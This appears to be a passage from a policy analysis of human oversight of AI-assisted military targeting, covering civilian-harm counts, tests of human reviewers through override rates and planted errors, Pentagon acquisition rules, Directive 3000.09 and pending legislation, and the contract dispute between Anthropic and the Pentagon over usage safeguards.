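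Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that supports independent review as well as internal record-keeping. At present, details of AI use often emerge by accident. Just Security reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated, in a lawsuit against xAI, that the company's Grok chatbot had contributed to work in Maven that supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Central Command, however, could not say whether Maven had supported the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

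### Counting the dead

Even a complete record is of little use if nobody knows that a strike harmed civilians. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The count leaves out deaths from airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Just Security, which regards the people killed in the boat strikes as civilians, put their number at more than 200 by July 2026. The two figures cover different periods, so they cannot be added together, but the official total depends on which operations the Pentagon includes.

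Congress ordered the Pentagon in 2018 to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine for reducing civilian deaths. The Trump administration has sought to close it but would need Congress to change the law, a defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine. With fewer staff for this work, the Pentagon would probably confirm fewer cases of civilian harm, so a fall in the official count could reflect weaker investigation rather than safer strikes.

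### Testing the reviewers

Armed forces can also look for weak review before anyone dies. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject:

Override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones the reviewer rejects, and f is the share of right ones the reviewer rejects.

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 80 of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. A careless reviewer rejects 98 at random, including about ten of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 9.8 per cent, but the careful reviewer approves 20 wrong recommendations and the careless one approves about 90.

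Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. If developers improve the program so that only 20 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the careful reviewer's override rate falls to about 3.6 per cent, which a supervisor might mistake for complacency. Requiring a minimum override rate would be worse still, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct recommendations.

Testers can measure c directly by planting errors, since they know which files are wrong, but they need fairly large samples. If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 63 and 90 per cent. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take about 250 planted files, so a force might have to test whole teams rather than individuals.

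Reviewers may also learn to recognize files with planted errors, or take more care during an exercise. Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Copies of files that led to real mistakes would make better tests than invented ones. Planting errors during live operations would test reviewers at their normal level of attention, but it would be reckless without a reliable block to stop a false target from reaching a weapon.

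Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill allows a waiver of its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate does not exceed that of trained human operators. A system that meets this standard can still do more harm overall, because with the same error rate as people, it would make ten times as many errors if it enabled ten times as many strikes.

### What the purchasing rules leave out

Some of the records an investigator needs will exist only if the Pentagon asked for them when it bought the software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Daniel Lugo and James Davis of Purdue University traced two hypothetical programs through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. One was a targeting tool that combined optical imagery, radar and intercepted signals, and the other was a conventional flight planner that calculated fuel-efficient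 routes.

One assessment rated whether the rules gave a program office explicit, partial or no practical direction on five concerns, first for a flight planner and then for a targeting tool. The rules were generally adequate for the flight planner on all five. For the targeting tool, they gave explicit direction only on testing.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting tool | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
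| Data | Partial | No set requirements for recording the origin of training data, the quality of labels or dataset versions |
| Testing | Explicit | Guidance specific to AI is in separate documents that an office might miss |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Updates | Partial | No set point at which declining performance triggers retraining or fresh approval |
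| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review gate |

Rules written for ordinary software are not enough for AI decision support. A mission planner can check a route against fuel, weight and weather, and the same inputs give the same answer, but a targeting reviewer has to judge a probabilistic recommendation and recognise when the system is being used in conditions it does not suit. If the tool fails, investigators might also be unable to tell corrupted training data from an ordinary software flaw, because no record links the software release to its training data.

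Lugo and Davis warn that an office might treat a retrained model as a routine update and skip the checks the model needs. They recommend a separate route for AI within the software-buying process. This route would require an annex on data and define the conditions that trigger retraining, rollback and new approval.

A single person who had worked in defence acquisition assigned the ratings, so another expert might have rated some items differently. The study shows what the rules did not specify as of November 2025. A capable program office could fill the gaps itself if it knew what to ask for.

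### Directive 3000.09 and the proposals to extend it

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, not software that only recommends a target. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. The directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons, although the deputy secretary can waive most of that review in cases of urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense.

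President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and called for a review every year. Whether the Pentagon has issued the new text is unconfirmed. The memorandum does not call for the directive to cover decision support. It says that commanders remain accountable, but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, not the protection of civilians in war zones.

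The House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill would go further. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would extend the directive to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including those for planning, target development and weaponeering. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a big change. Clark said a human planning staff has built-in checks because specialists in different fields work on the same plan, whereas an AI's route to a plan is almost impossible to follow.

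The phrase "materially influence" could also cover a program that only searches satellite images. The Pentagon would need lighter rules for such tools so that reviewing harmless software doesn't take time away from reviewing dangerous software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes instead that regulation treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

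The Senate version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. As Just Security described it in July, the bill would require commanders and operators to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", follow the law and understand the operational context. That wording fits a drone better than software that ranks targets, because a ranked list does not itself use force. The bill would also require training in how to question or override AI output, and a repository of system failures. The repository might omit a strike that went wrong because a program correctly displayed an old database entry.

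None of the Senate proposals Just Security examined deals with the pace of operations or requires a review after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm. The House and Senate still had to agree on a final text, which usually comes to a vote in December or January. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that Congress could usefully add a law making people central to decisions on force. A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than its own directive. But Senator Mike Rounds warned in the same article that any policy could be outdated within six months.

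On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing on military AI. According to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the hearing was to examine gaps in governance, the erosion of human control and whether existing law is sufficient. The witnesses included Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, which has researched and campaigned on the loss of human control over the use of force for more than a decade. The commission can draw attention to the problem but cannot advance legislation.

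### International rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, when the parties to a treaty on conventional weapons agreed a mandate for talks. The UN's New Agenda for Peace, published in 2023, called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Experts were still discussing a draft text in 2025, and Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement about how to define the weapons. A text on autonomous weapons would probably not cover software that leaves the decision to a person.

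The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, mentions decision support. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It calls for rigorous testing, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, and training that reduces automation bias. It says that a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data and documentation behind a system. The declaration is not legally binding, and it gives outside investigators no right to see this material.

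### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With few binding rules in place, a supplier can try to set limits by contract. Anthropic did so for its model Claude, with safeguards against its use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use", but Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the safeguards. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. According to Just Security, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

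The government bases its case on the chain of command and on reliability in wartime. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and a supplier that withdrew its software during an operation could put soldiers' lives at risk. The White House memorandum says that no company should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, but they can grant waivers of up to a year.

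The case for Anthropic's position is that "any lawful use" is a weak limit where the law sets few restrictions. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive and waive much of the review the directive requires. A contract can bind the buyer in the meantime, and a developer may know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable.

Contract terms have practical limits as a form of oversight, whichever side is right. A company may not be able to see how officers use its model on a classified network. Its main way to enforce the terms is to withdraw the product, which has less effect when a competitor can replace it. The weapons safeguard covered fully autonomous weapons, so it would not by itself have prevented the use of Claude to help rank targets for a person to approve.

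Other contract terms could support oversight without giving the company a veto. A contract could require a complete log of the model's outputs, notice to the developer of new kinds of use, and retesting after each major change. The memorandum's ban on unapproved changes could also help, because the Pentagon would know which version of a model its officers were using when they approved a strike.
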